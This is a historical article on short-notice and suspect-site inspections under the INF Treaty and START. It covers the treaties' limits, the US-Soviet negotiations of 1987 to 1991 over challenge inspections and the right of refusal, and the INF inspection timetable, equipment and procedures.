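# Short-Notice and Suspect-Site Inspections under the INF Treaty and START

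## What the INF Treaty and START limited, and how each was checked

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, they agreed to cut the long-range nuclear forces they aimed at each other. Both treaties provided for on-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit places on the other's territory or bases, sometimes within hours of naming the place. No earlier nuclear arms treaty in force between the two countries had allowed such inspections.

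### The limits

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The treaty, printed with a short official history in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty*, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, together with their launchers. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. The ban applied to missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, as Harahan notes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspectors.

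The SS-20, a Soviet mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, had caused the alarm. The American weapons were the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, which the United States had begun to deploy in Western Europe in 1983. The Soviet Union bore the larger burden, declaring 1,752 missiles to the United States' 859 in the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding (the data memorandum), where the parties listed their sites and missiles. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, a total that includes some types outside those two figures.

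The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and expired in 2001, so the treaty operated without inspections for its last 18 years. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. In August 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either.

START, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, capped forces rather than abolishing them as the INF Treaty had. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, each side could keep 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and the parties multiplied that number by the missiles deployed to get the accountable total.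 Inspectors therefore only had to check that a given missile carried no more than its assigned number, instead of counting every warhead in the country.

START's sublimit of 1,100 warheads on each side's mobile ICBMs explains much of its inspection system. These intercontinental ballistic missiles travel on road or rail launchers, which makes them harder for satellites to count than missiles in silos. In practice the sublimit constrained only the Soviet Union, which had the single-warhead SS-25 on trucks and the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that the United States did not know how many of these missiles Soviet factories had already built, and worried that some could be in storage, outside the count. START therefore also limited spares to 250 non-deployed missiles and 110 non-deployed launchers for mobile ICBMs.

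START took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All four became parties to START by signing the Lisbon Protocol in May 1992. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)*, the last three also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's accession to that treaty allowed START to enter into force on 5 December 1994. The parties completed START's reductions in 2001, and the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they could have extended it by five years but were already negotiating a replacement, New START, which lasted from 2011 to February 2026.

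The INF Treaty was already in operation when the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States treated twelve former republics as successors to the treaty, and six of them had sites open to inspection. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine participated actively. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, did not take part in meetings or inspections. Even this small increase in the number of parties required new arrival airports, new communication links and a new agreement on who paid for what.

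### From satellites to inspectors

According to Harahan, American governments had proposed on-site inspection for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty, with little success. Moscow did accept inspection in places where there should be no military secrets to see. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allows visits to installations in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows them on the moon. Moscow was less willing to accept inspections on Soviet territory. Woolf recounts that in the early 1960s the two governments left underground explosions out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty partly because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections a wider ban would need.

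The arms treaties of the 1970s did not provide for inspectors. Each state monitored the other with its national technical means, the diplomatic term for its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them. This worked tolerably for large fixed objects such as missile silos, but less well for missiles on trucks.

Soviet policy then changed in less than a year. In September 1986 the Soviet Union joined 34 other states in the Stockholm Document, which let small teams of officers carry out inspections of large military exercises in Europe, which the host state could not refuse. All the signatories together carried out only five such inspections in 1987. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Moscow agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification of a missile treaty. The draft INF Treaty that Soviet negotiators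 presented in April 1987 included on-site inspections, and by July they had accepted in principle an exchange of data, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspection of missile stocks and facilities. During the INF Treaty's first year the two sides had the right to more than 340 inspections.

It is harder to establish why Moscow changed its position than when it did. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that most experts see the treaties as a result of improved relations, not their cause. If so, the two governments could agree on inspections once they had begun to trust each other a little more, and there is less reason to credit the inspections with creating that trust.

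### How the checks depended on one another

Each government learned most of what it knew about the other's missiles from satellites, and only a small part from inspectors. An inspection was of little use without a declaration to check.

The data memorandum listed nine SS-20s, nine launchers and nine fixed shelters at the Soviet missile base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, and gave the base's coordinates to the second of arc. That made Postavy a declared site, one that a party has listed as holding, or having held, limited items. The parties updated all such entries every six months and sent notifications in between. For example, if missiles left Postavy for another site, the Soviet Union had to report the journey within 48 hours of its end, with the dates, times and places of departure and arrival. An American team could therefore work out in advance how many missiles it should find there,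 and any other number needed an explanation. Without the declaration, the team could have counted the missiles at Postavy that day but couldn't have checked whether the number was right.

The treaty also restricted where missiles could be. Until they were destroyed, SS-20s had to be in the listed deployment areas or support facilities, or in transit between them for no more than 25 days. This rule made satellite monitoring much easier, because a single picture of an SS-20 parked somewhere else, with no transit to account for it, would have been evidence of a violation without a count of the missiles.

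Satellites could look almost anywhere, but they could not watch continuously or see through roofs. Inspectors could go inside buildings, but only at a particular place for a limited period. The treaties also tried to let satellites see more. For up to three years, either party could ask the other to open the shelters at a base for longer-range road-mobile missiles and display the missiles. The host had six hours to do this and had to leave everything in the open until twelve hours after the request. Each party could make six requests a year.

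Satellite pictures could also guide the choice of inspection site. The Soviet Union had declared 130 INF sites, and the United States had a yearly quota of 20 short-notice inspections in the first years. With so few inspections, a government had good reason to choose sites where its pictures showed something odd.

START tied declarations more closely to individual missiles. The parties recorded the serial number on every mobile ICBM in a shared database, so inspectors could read the number on a missile and check whether it belonged at that base. This would have made it hard to slip a hidden missile into the declared force, but inspectors would never have seen one that stayed in an unlisted building. Woolf acknowledges that the system could not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and conceal some extra missiles, though it made the effort more complicated and raised the risk of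 discovery if those missiles ever joined the declared force.

The negotiators knew that verification would not provide certainty. The United States usually judged verification by whether it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration argued that verification should also catch smaller violations that called for a political response. But when Paul Nitze, one of the administration's senior arms control advisers, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed. That is close to the older standard, which is also the fairer one for judging what the inspections later found and missed.

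### The kinds of inspection

Harahan counts five types of inspection under the INF Treaty. START had twelve, plus continuous monitoring at factory gates, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American commentary that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online.

| Inspection | Purpose | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|---|
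| Baseline | Test the first declaration at each site | Days 30 to 90 after entry into force | Days 45 to 165 after entry into force |
| Short-notice (INF) or data update (START) | Test whether later declarations still hold | 20 a year, then 15, then 10 | 15 a year, including suspect-site inspections |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site has ended its treaty-limited activity | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure | Within 60 days of notice of closure |
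| Elimination | Confirm the destruction of missiles, launchers and other items | At designated elimination sites | Also covered the conversion of bombers |
| Suspect-site | Confirm that a facility on an agreed list is not secretly assembling mobile ICBMs | None | Within the quota of 15 |
| Portal monitoring | Check what leaves a missile factory | One plant in each country | Assembly plants for mobile ICBMs |

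In a "short-notice" inspection, inspectors name the site only after they arrive at a point of entry, the airport or city where the treaty requires them to land. Under the INF Treaty, the term refers to the yearly quota inspections. Under START, it covered seven of the twelve inspection types, including suspect-site inspections. Other short-notice inspections under START included ten a year to check the number of warheads on a missile and three a year at sites that had already closed.

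Despite their name, suspect-site inspections were also limited to facilities on a list that both governments had agreed, so inspectors could not visit just any site they suspected. The two sides had bargained over this restriction for a long time. Suspect-site inspections also counted toward the same quota of 15 as data-update inspections, so each one left the inspecting side with one fewer visit to an ordinary missile base.

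Portal monitoring meant permanently stationing inspectors at a factory's gate. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed although one of its stages looked like a stage of the SS-20. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived beside the plant and checked that no SS-20 left it disguised as an SS-25. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Under START, the purpose of portal monitoring became counting new mobile ICBMs. The United States had none in service, so it agreed to treat its silo-based Peacekeeper missile as mobile, which allowed Moscow to monitor an American factory.

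### The inspectors and the commissions

On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Secretary of Defense to create the On-Site Inspection Agency. Planners had considered giving the work to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but it had only 188 employees and the inspections might begin within months. The new agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, was a Soviet specialist who spoke Russian. He started in February with about 40 people in borrowed offices in Washington. Their job was to inspect Soviet sites and to escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. The host country's escorts met the inspectors at the point of entry, stayed with them throughout the visit, answered their questions and took photographs for them.

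The Soviet Union assigned both inspections and treaty messages to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its Ministry of Defence, under General Vladimir Medvedev. The two countries had agreed in September 1987 to set up a centre in each capital as a permanent channel for messages about missile launches and other nuclear dangers. Under the INF Treaty, signed three months later, the centres also carried data updates, notices of missile movements and announcements that an inspection team was on its way. They later carried START's notifications too. The American centre, in the State Department, handled only the messages. Medvedev thought it was better to combine messages and inspections, as the Soviet centre did.

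The two sides met to handle disputes in the Special Verification Commission under the INF Treaty and in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission under START. Much of the commissions' work was technical. In December 1989, for example, the INF commission produced a long agreement on inspection equipment, notifications, and the housing and transport of inspectors. Inspections had begun a year and a half earlier under provisional rules.

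Neither commission could rule that a party had broken the treaty. Podvig and Woolf stress that the two governments created no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or enforce compliance. Inspectors reported what they had seen, analysts at home compared their reports with satellite images and the declarations, and political leaders decided how to interpret the findings. A government that suspected a violation could seek an explanation or a correction through the commission or ordinary diplomacy. If it got neither, it could adjust its own forces or, as a last resort, withdraw, which required six months' notice under the INF Treaty.

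## Why both governments confined inspection to listed sites, 1987 to 1991

In March 1987 the United States proposed letting its inspectors visit unlisted Soviet sites. The INF Treaty, which it signed that December, gave inspectors no such right, and in START it accepted only a right to request such visits, which the other side could refuse. The best-documented resistance came from American intelligence agencies and NATO allies, once they began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see, and Soviet secrecy explains less of the retreat than one might expect.

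### The American proposal of March 1987

On 12 March 1987, American negotiators in Geneva presented verification measures for a draft treaty that would have left each side 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later wrote a history of the talks for the Senate, which Staples (1988) circulated as *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*. According to this history, the measures included short-notice inspections of both declared sites and "suspect sites". Officials and journalists also called inspections of suspect sites "challenge inspections", which is the clearer name because START later used "suspect-site inspection" for visits to facilities on an agreed list.

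The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* quotes an official who said a government would have had to admit challenge inspectors "on demand", with no right of refusal. In principle, Soviet inspectors could have asked to see CIA headquarters. The official expected Soviet restraint, because the United States would then ask to see KGB headquarters, and Moscow stood to lose more than it gained from the exchange. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported that one plan under consideration that year gave the host only two hours' notice.

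By June the American proposal covered only facilities that either government owned or operated and where intermediate-range missiles might be present, and it set a quota. It applied in the two countries and in the European countries that hosted American missiles. Because the Soviet state owned nearly every factory, the proposal covered almost all Soviet industry but left out most industry in the United States.

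The case for challenge inspections was that a government planning to keep forbidden missiles would not keep them at a declared base, so inspectors limited to those bases could confirm only that the declaration was accurate as far as it went. An administration statement in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* concedes that the treaty as signed could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles, and that only "anytime, anywhere inspections without a possibility of refusal" would have gone further. American conservatives worried most about how Moscow might use a hidden force. *The Verification Issue*, an August 1987 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that Moscow could unveil new nuclear capabilities in the middle of a crisis.

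### What Moscow offered in return

Gorbachev had endorsed on-site inspection before he saw the American package, and had reportedly told American visitors that his own proposals might be more demanding. On 14 April 1987 he offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more comprehensive system than the United States was ready for, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified papers with commentary. Its commentary concludes that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal.

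The negotiating texts do not fully support this. Thirteen days after Gorbachev's offer, Soviet negotiators presented a draft treaty that contained most of the American measures in some form but omitted challenge inspections. In other respects the draft went further than the American one, allowing inspection of test ranges, American bases in third countries, and private plants. By June, Soviet negotiators wanted access to American bases in all third countries, and to any site in the areas of Western Europe where American missiles stood, even if the United States neither owned nor ran it. In public they claimed the right to inspect any American base or factory anywhere.

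In September a State Department (1987) briefing book described the Soviet position as a proposal to develop criteria for inspecting "any U.S. military base or manufacturing plant, public or private, in the world". Moscow had therefore neither rejected challenge inspections nor agreed to a rule for them. In American officials' accounts, the Soviet proposals were specific about American sites and vague about Soviet ones. Those officials were not neutral, and the history Staples circulated was for senators about to vote on the treaty.

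Maynard Glitman, who led the American INF delegation, thought the Soviet offers were partly a bluff. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history from an association of American diplomats, he recalls that Soviet negotiators began to take positions "seemingly more open than ours" to score propaganda points, and doubts that they were prepared to carry some of them out. The Soviet draft of START, the treaty on long-range missiles, supports this view. Presented on 31 July 1987, it provided for some on-site inspection but none at suspect sites. If the Soviet government had really wanted inspectors to have such wide access, it would presumably have asked for it in START as well.

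Even if the Soviet demand for access to private plants was partly mischief, it also addressed a real inequality in the American formula, which would have let American inspectors ask to enter almost any Soviet factory but kept Soviet inspectors from asking to enter privately owned American ones. Washington withdrew its own demand before anyone found out whether Moscow was bluffing.

### Washington narrows its demand

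In the last week of August 1987, American negotiators presented a much smaller inspection plan that dropped permanent monitoring of missile plants (later restored at Votkinsk and Magna) and allowed far fewer challenge inspections. Within two days, American officials had given the press two different explanations for the change.

In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, unnamed officials said the main reason for the limits was opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), the FBI and the Department of Energy (which builds nuclear warheads) wanted to ban challenge inspections wherever inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet inspectors looking for American missiles near their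 own sensitive bases. A secondary reason, the officials said, was that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles worldwide, which made a secret force harder to maintain.

A day later the State Department gave only the secondary reason. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the department's spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, denied that the United States had softened its position. She argued that there would be far fewer opportunities to cheat once the two sides had destroyed a whole class of missiles and its supporting facilities. Yet Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the same newspaper that the Soviets must not be able to use verification "to acquire a great deal more of our technology".

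The argument from the worldwide ban predated that week. American negotiators had been telling their Soviet counterparts since April that a complete ban would be simpler to verify. The argument has some merit, since a hidden missile force needs repairs, trained crews and test flights, all of which a complete ban would make illegal. But it cannot explain the terms of the new plan. By September the United States wanted challenge inspections only for a limited number of years, in certain categories of facility, and in the United States and the Soviet Union. The plan no longer covered Western Europe, and the British and West German objections gave a reason for that exemption that a worldwide ban did not.

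The Soviets had spent months demanding more access than the Americans would give, but their spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the change and predicted that diplomats could now solve the remaining problems, Time reported. The objections came from Americans. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation objected that the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets would not cheat, and Senator Orrin Hatch, usually an ally of the White House, predicted an outcry for stronger measures. Some supporters of arms control were also disappointed because they had hoped for a precedent for later treaties.

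The question stayed open into November. Frank Carlucci, who had been Reagan's national security adviser that summer, said then that negotiators should adopt the tougher proposal wherever the two sides disagreed. *Arms Pact to 'Tilt' to Stiff Verification*, the Los Angeles Times report that carried his remark, also quotes officials who admitted that some Soviet demands went beyond what the United States and its allies would permit. Folder titles at the Reagan Library show that the White House was still working on suspect-site inspections on 6 and 7 November.

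Carlucci's rule did not cover undeclared places. The official summary printed with the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the INF Treaty limits short-notice inspections to declared and formerly declared facilities. Some press coverage got this wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* reported that the agreement provided for challenge inspections of places where one side suspected the other of hiding missiles, but that provision was in the March proposal, not the treaty.

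### Did Washington ask because it expected a refusal?

Time reported in the summer of 1987 that some hard-liners had seen the strict demands as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement. On this account, the administration retreated because Moscow had called its bluff. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told the magazine that "nobody thought seriously" about the consequences for the United States if Soviet inspectors used the same rights. A Pentagon official said colleagues were horrified by the thought of Soviets walking around a missile plant run by the contractor Martin Marietta.

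It is well documented that officials expected at least a partial refusal. In March, few believed that the Kremlin would accept the package in all its detail. Expecting a partial refusal is normal for an opening bid and is different from making the bid to wreck the talks. Time did not name the hard-liners or show that they had written the proposal. The administration had also delayed the package to consult the allies whose bases it would open to Soviet inspectors, and the official who discussed CIA headquarters had at least considered what would happen if Moscow agreed.

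Reagan also had a domestic political motive for on-site inspection. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that he had spent years telling the public that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so on-site inspection had to be a mainstay of the INF Treaty whatever its technical value.

Glitman remembers a less calculated process, in which American officials would imagine a way to cheat, devise an inspection to prevent it, and then think of a way round the inspection. Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff called the result the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. By closing every loophole, the Americans had produced a proposal that would let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a Kellogg's factory to check whether anyone was building missiles there. It took the Americans some time to appreciate that the Soviets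 would gain every inspection right they added for themselves.

This kind of carelessness explains the record better than a plan to sabotage the talks. Some hard-liners may well have hoped for a refusal, but there is little evidence that this was the administration's policy.

### START and the right of refusal

START posed a harder problem because both sides would keep long-range missiles and the factories that made them. The United States had to worry about extra missiles that looked exactly like legal ones, and it could no longer argue that a missile was illegal simply because it existed.

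Reagan settled the American position on 24 October 1988, in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 318* (1988). It had two parts:

- Either party could ask to inspect any place on the other's territory that the other government owned or had under contract, if it suspected illegal missile activity there. The other party could refuse, but would then have to make a good-faith effort to resolve the concern in another way.
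- The parties would agree before signature on a list of facilities open to short-notice inspection, with no right of refusal. The list would consist mainly of plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors.

The right of refusal therefore entered the American position under the president who had demanded inspections without one 19 months earlier.

The emphasis on rocket motors came from concern about mobile ICBMs. A plant that made solid-fuel motors of the right size could supply an undeclared missile. Reagan wanted portal monitoring at the plants of most concern and directed that every other solid-motor plant be open to inspection under one of the two procedures. The directive acknowledges that occasional inspections could not fully replace permanent monitoring.

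Reagan also gave officials until 15 November to recommend which American facilities to offer for the list and which Soviet facilities the United States would need in return. From the beginning, then, the United States had to offer facilities it was willing to open to inspection in order to get Soviet facilities listed.

### The satellite builders' objections

The National Reconnaissance Office had the most detailed objections. It built and operated American spy satellites, and its existence was secret until 1992. Its director, Martin Faga, set out the objections in *Suspect Site Inspection (SSI) For START*, a memorandum of 7 March 1990 to the staff who coordinated the intelligence agencies. Faga wanted an "unambiguous right of refusal" and warned that some agencies were considering arrangements without one.

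Faga's main argument was that satellites would remain the chief means of monitoring any arms treaty. If Soviet inspectors learned what the satellites could do, Moscow could find ways to defeat them, and the United States would lose more verification than it gained. The argument was a serious one, though it also served his agency's interests.

Much of the satellite work took place in contractors' plants and at launch bases. Many of the buildings, and some of the satellite shipping containers, were large enough to hold a long-range missile, so the Soviets could plausibly have asked to inspect them. Faga wanted to exempt some facilities permanently and others only when a particular satellite was inside. The locations changed with programmes and contracts, so any fixed list of exempt sites would soon have been out of date.

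The office also asked for a week to decide on each request, three more weeks to prepare the site, and a limit of eight hours on the inspection itself. Four weeks was far from short notice, since a government could remove a hidden mobile missile in much less time. Faga answered that the United States would watch a suspected Soviet site by satellite in the meantime and catch any attempt to clear it. But satellite coverage had gaps, so catching the removal would have depended a good deal on luck.

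Faga made a stronger practical case against movement restrictions at undeclared places. Under the INF Treaty, the host had to keep missiles, and anything that could hide one, on the site from the moment inspectors named it. Faga pointed out that this worked only because everyone knew in advance which facilities it affected. A contractor's plant might have no chain of command to pass on the order. Public highways and commercial railways ran through some military bases. Stopping movement at Vandenberg or Cape Canaveral, the two main launch bases, could delay a launch at great expense. These problems would have remained even if neither country had any secrets to protect, because a host can prepare for an inspection at a few hours' notice only at places it knows inspectors may choose.

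### Private property, harassment and false alarms

Senator Dale Bumpers, a Democrat from Arkansas, argued in 1987 that Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private American facilities. Pentagon officials doubted this, and the State Department's spokesman said it was too early to tell. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. The Soviet demand for access to any private plant in the world would have raised this problem directly. The 1988 proposal avoided most of it by covering only places that a government owned or had under contract, since a company that takes government money can agree to inspection as a condition.

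Inspecting contractors' plants raised questions of secrecy as well as law. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Inputs for Suspect Site Inspection (SSI) Terms of Reference* (1988) recommended that each request name a single building, because a request for a whole plant could expose work unrelated to missiles.

People on both sides of the argument over challenge inspections worried about harassment. The official who defended these inspections in March 1987 relied on the threat of retaliation to deter frivolous ones. The National Reconnaissance Office did not trust that threat. In a 1990 note to the National Security Council staff, *"Unlisted" Suspect Site Inspection Requests Under START*, the office asked for a yearly limit on requests, so that Soviet officials would have to concentrate on real concerns about missiles. It also wanted to require some evidence of illegal activity with each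 request and to limit repeat visits to places of intelligence interest.

The negotiators at first underestimated the risk of false alarms. Near the end of the INF talks, Glitman's team discovered that the United States had rockets, used for launching satellites and similar work, that looked much like the missiles it was about to ban. The people who ran those programmes had not known that the treaty might affect them. The Soviet Union had similar rockets, and the two sides exchanged diagrams. Since even the American negotiators had not known about their own country's rockets, Soviet inspectors at an unlisted site could easily have mistaken something legal for a violation.

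A clean inspection would not necessarily have ended the matter. In a January 1990 note, the reconnaissance office imagined the reaction at home if American inspectors found nothing: "you just didn't get there fast enough this time". The office expected this prospect to keep requests rare. The right to refuse an inspection was also politically harder to use than it looked on paper, because a refusal would look like guilt. In 1988 the office was already concerned that political pressure might open some of its facilities.

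### The result in 1991

START kept the structure of Reagan's directive. Each side listed three facilities for suspect-site inspection and could not refuse inspections there. Either side could also request a special-access visit elsewhere, but the other could refuse it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, an American government commentary, describes these visits as roughly equivalent to suspect-site inspection with a right of refusal. The parties would negotiate the procedures for each visit separately, which the United States had wanted in order to protect sensitive facilities.

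The treaty did not give inspectors the separate yearly quota for listed facilities that Reagan's directive had sought. Even so, Moscow had moved a long way from its July 1987 draft, which contained no suspect-site inspections. Its reasons for preferring a short list are less well documented than Washington's. A short list protected Soviet factories and laboratories just as it protected American ones, and Gerasimov's relief in August 1987 suggests that Soviet officials recognized this early.

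## INF short-notice inspections of declared missile sites

After Washington gave up its demand to visit unlisted sites, short-notice inspections were the closest the INF Treaty came to allowing surprise inspections. They could take place only at sites on the treaty's list, although Richter writes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that they could happen "anytime, anywhere". Even at listed sites the surprise was partial, because the host government knew at least 20 hours in advance that it would have to open one of them, though usually not which one. The chosen site then had up to nine hours before the inspectors arrived.

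### The timetable

The rules come from the treaty's inspection protocol. The Dutch government printed the full English text in its official treaty series, the Tractatenblad, as part of *Overeenkomst tussen de Verenigde Staten van Amerika en het Koninkrijk België* (1988), because the Netherlands was one of five allied countries that had to admit Soviet inspectors to American missile sites. The table applies the rules to a hypothetical inspection in which the inspectors give the shortest notice allowed and all parties then use the full time available.

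| Step | Limit in the protocol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting government announces a visit | At least 16 hours before landing | Monday 06:00 |
| Team lands at the point of entry | | Monday 22:00 |
| Team leader names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing | Tuesday 02:00 |
| Movement restrictions begin at the site | Within 1 hour of the naming | Tuesday 03:00 |
| Team reaches the site | Within 9 hours of the naming | Tuesday 11:00 |
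| Briefings end and the inspection starts | Within 1 hour of reaching the site | Tuesday 12:00 |
| Inspection ends | After 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escort agrees | Wednesday 12:00 |
| Both sides have signed the report | Within 4 hours of the end | Wednesday 16:00 |

The announcement, sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, had to give the point of entry, the time of arrival, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the time when the team leader would name the site. If the team waited the full 24 hours after landing to name it, the host knew an inspection was coming at least 40 hours before it learned the location. Part of the wait gave the escorts time to examine the team's equipment, which they had to do before the team left the airport.

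A team leader could also name the site earlier than announced, but this gained the inspectors nothing. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the treaty commission produced in December 1989, the host's nine hours still ran from the announced time.

The announced point of entry revealed more about the inspectors' destination in some countries than in others, because they had to land at the one nearest the site they wanted. According to Harahan, Moscow served 72 sites in the western Soviet Union, so a landing there revealed little. But Italy, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia had only one INF site each. When Soviet inspectors announced a flight to Rome, the Americans could tell, at least 20 hours before any movement restrictions began, that the team would ask for the cruise missile base at Comiso, in Sicily.

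Until the inspection began, the restrictions only barred the host from removing missiles, missile stages, launchers and support equipment covered by the treaty. The host had an hour to put the ban into effect, and these items could leave during that hour. No inspector was at the site to check compliance while the team travelled there, so the inspecting side relied on the base commander and whatever its satellites happened to photograph. Once the inspection started, no vehicle large enough to carry a treaty item could leave until inspectors at the exit had checked it.

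### Nine hours to reach the site

The host had to transport the inspectors from the airport to the site. Harahan argues that neither country could have met the nine-hour limit without dedicated aircraft. Coordinates in the data memorandum's section on *Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment* put Bayram-Ali in what is now Turkmenistan, about 2,700 kilometres from Moscow in a straight line. Kattakurgan, in what is now Uzbekistan, was about as far. Harahan names Bayram-Ali as the most distant site served from Moscow but gives the distance as "nearly 1,200 kilometers", which is far too low.

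An airliner needs roughly three and a half hours to fly 2,700 kilometres, and the host also had to allow time for loading, unloading and a road journey at each end. The host could meet the time limit, but with less time to spare than the official history suggests.

The United States had fewer sites but also had to cover long distances. Of the five sites served from Dulles airport outside Washington, only the Martin Marietta plant in Maryland was easy to reach. Soviet inspectors needed a flight and then a bus to reach Fort Sill in Oklahoma or the Longhorn ammunition plant in Texas. In the spring of 1988, the U.S. Air Force agreed to give these flights priority and to keep backup aircraft available in case of a breakdown.

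Diplomatic approval for a special flight into the Soviet Union usually took up to 30 days, too long for the inspection timetable. The two governments therefore agreed on standard air routes and standing clearances, and dropped the usual practice of putting a navigator or pilot from the host country on board. Inspectors held visas valid for at least two years, so they did not have to apply before each trip. American teams assembled in Frankfurt or at Yokota air base near Tokyo, then flew to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude, the eastern point of entry.

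At least an hour before a Soviet team left the airport to inspect a site in Western Europe, the United States had to tell the host country which site the team had chosen. The host country then had the right to decide the team's route.

### What ten inspectors could look at

A team had at most ten members, including a leader, a deputy and at least two people who spoke the host's language. Each government drew its teams from a list of up to 200 inspectors that the other government had reviewed in advance. The inspectors wore civilian clothes and badges. At the site they could split into groups of two or more. The host controlled the equipment that the groups used to talk to one another and provided the telephone line to the inspectors' embassy, so a team had good reason to assume that the host was listening.

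When the team arrived at an active base, the escort told the team leader how many missiles, launchers and other treaty items were there and provided a diagram showing where they were. The escort also had to report any missiles and launchers that belonged to the base but were elsewhere in its deployment area, the larger area in which mobile missiles could operate. The inspectors could count what was at the base, but they had only the escort's figures for missiles in the field.

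Inspectors had access to the whole site, but the protocol let them look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hold a treaty item. The 1989 agreement defined "big enough" as at least 99 percent of the item's size in every dimension. The shortest Soviet missile stage, the first stage of the SS-12, was 4.38 metres long and about a metre across. A filing cabinet was therefore off limits, and so was a large room if the host could show that the smallest treaty-limited missile, stage or launcher would not fit through the door. The size rule was a good answer to the fear of espionage that had done so much to narrow the treaty, because it let inspectors search thoroughly for missiles without giving them a reason to open small containers such as safes.

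Each American inspector carried a 30-metre tape measure, a 3-metre one, a plumb line, a torch, a compass and a "pi tape", which wraps around a cylinder to give its diameter. The team also brought two Polaroid cameras and four portable scales that could each bear nine tonnes. Inspectors carried all this to the site by hand. Harahan calls this a "low" technology approach. The main exception on short-notice visits was a neutron detector, used to tell the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20 inside a closed launch canister.

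Inspectors used these tools to compare what they found with the dimensions in the data memorandum. In the summer of 1988, one American team under Commander John Williams had measured all six Soviet missile systems, and later teams used its results as their standard. The 1989 agreement required inspectors to accept any measurement within three percent of the declared figure. For an SS-20, which was 16.49 metres long, that meant any length between about 16 and 17 metres.

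When the host declared that a large container did not hold a missile, it could either open the container or let the inspectors weigh it. If the container weighed at least 97 percent as much as a missile or stage that would fit inside, the host had to open it. But if the inspectors had forgotten their scales, or the scales had broken through no fault of the host, the host did not have to show them the contents in some other way.

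Inspectors could look inside a container and examine and measure the outside of a declared missile, but they could not take the missile apart or verify its warheads. The INF Treaty let both sides keep the nuclear warhead devices, so short-notice teams did not need to count them.

The rules differed at a site that had already closed. The host took all the measurements there, at the inspectors' request. If a covered object was as large as a treaty item, the host had to show that it was something else, for example by removing part of the cover.

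### How inspectors handled an "ambiguity"

The treaty never formally defined an "ambiguity", but inspectors used the word for anything they saw that did not seem to fit the treaty or the declarations. Harahan gives the example of a building or object that did not match its description in the treaty documents. An inspector who noticed an ambiguity had to raise it promptly with the escort, who had to give whatever explanation was needed to resolve it. The inspectors might have no further questions after that.

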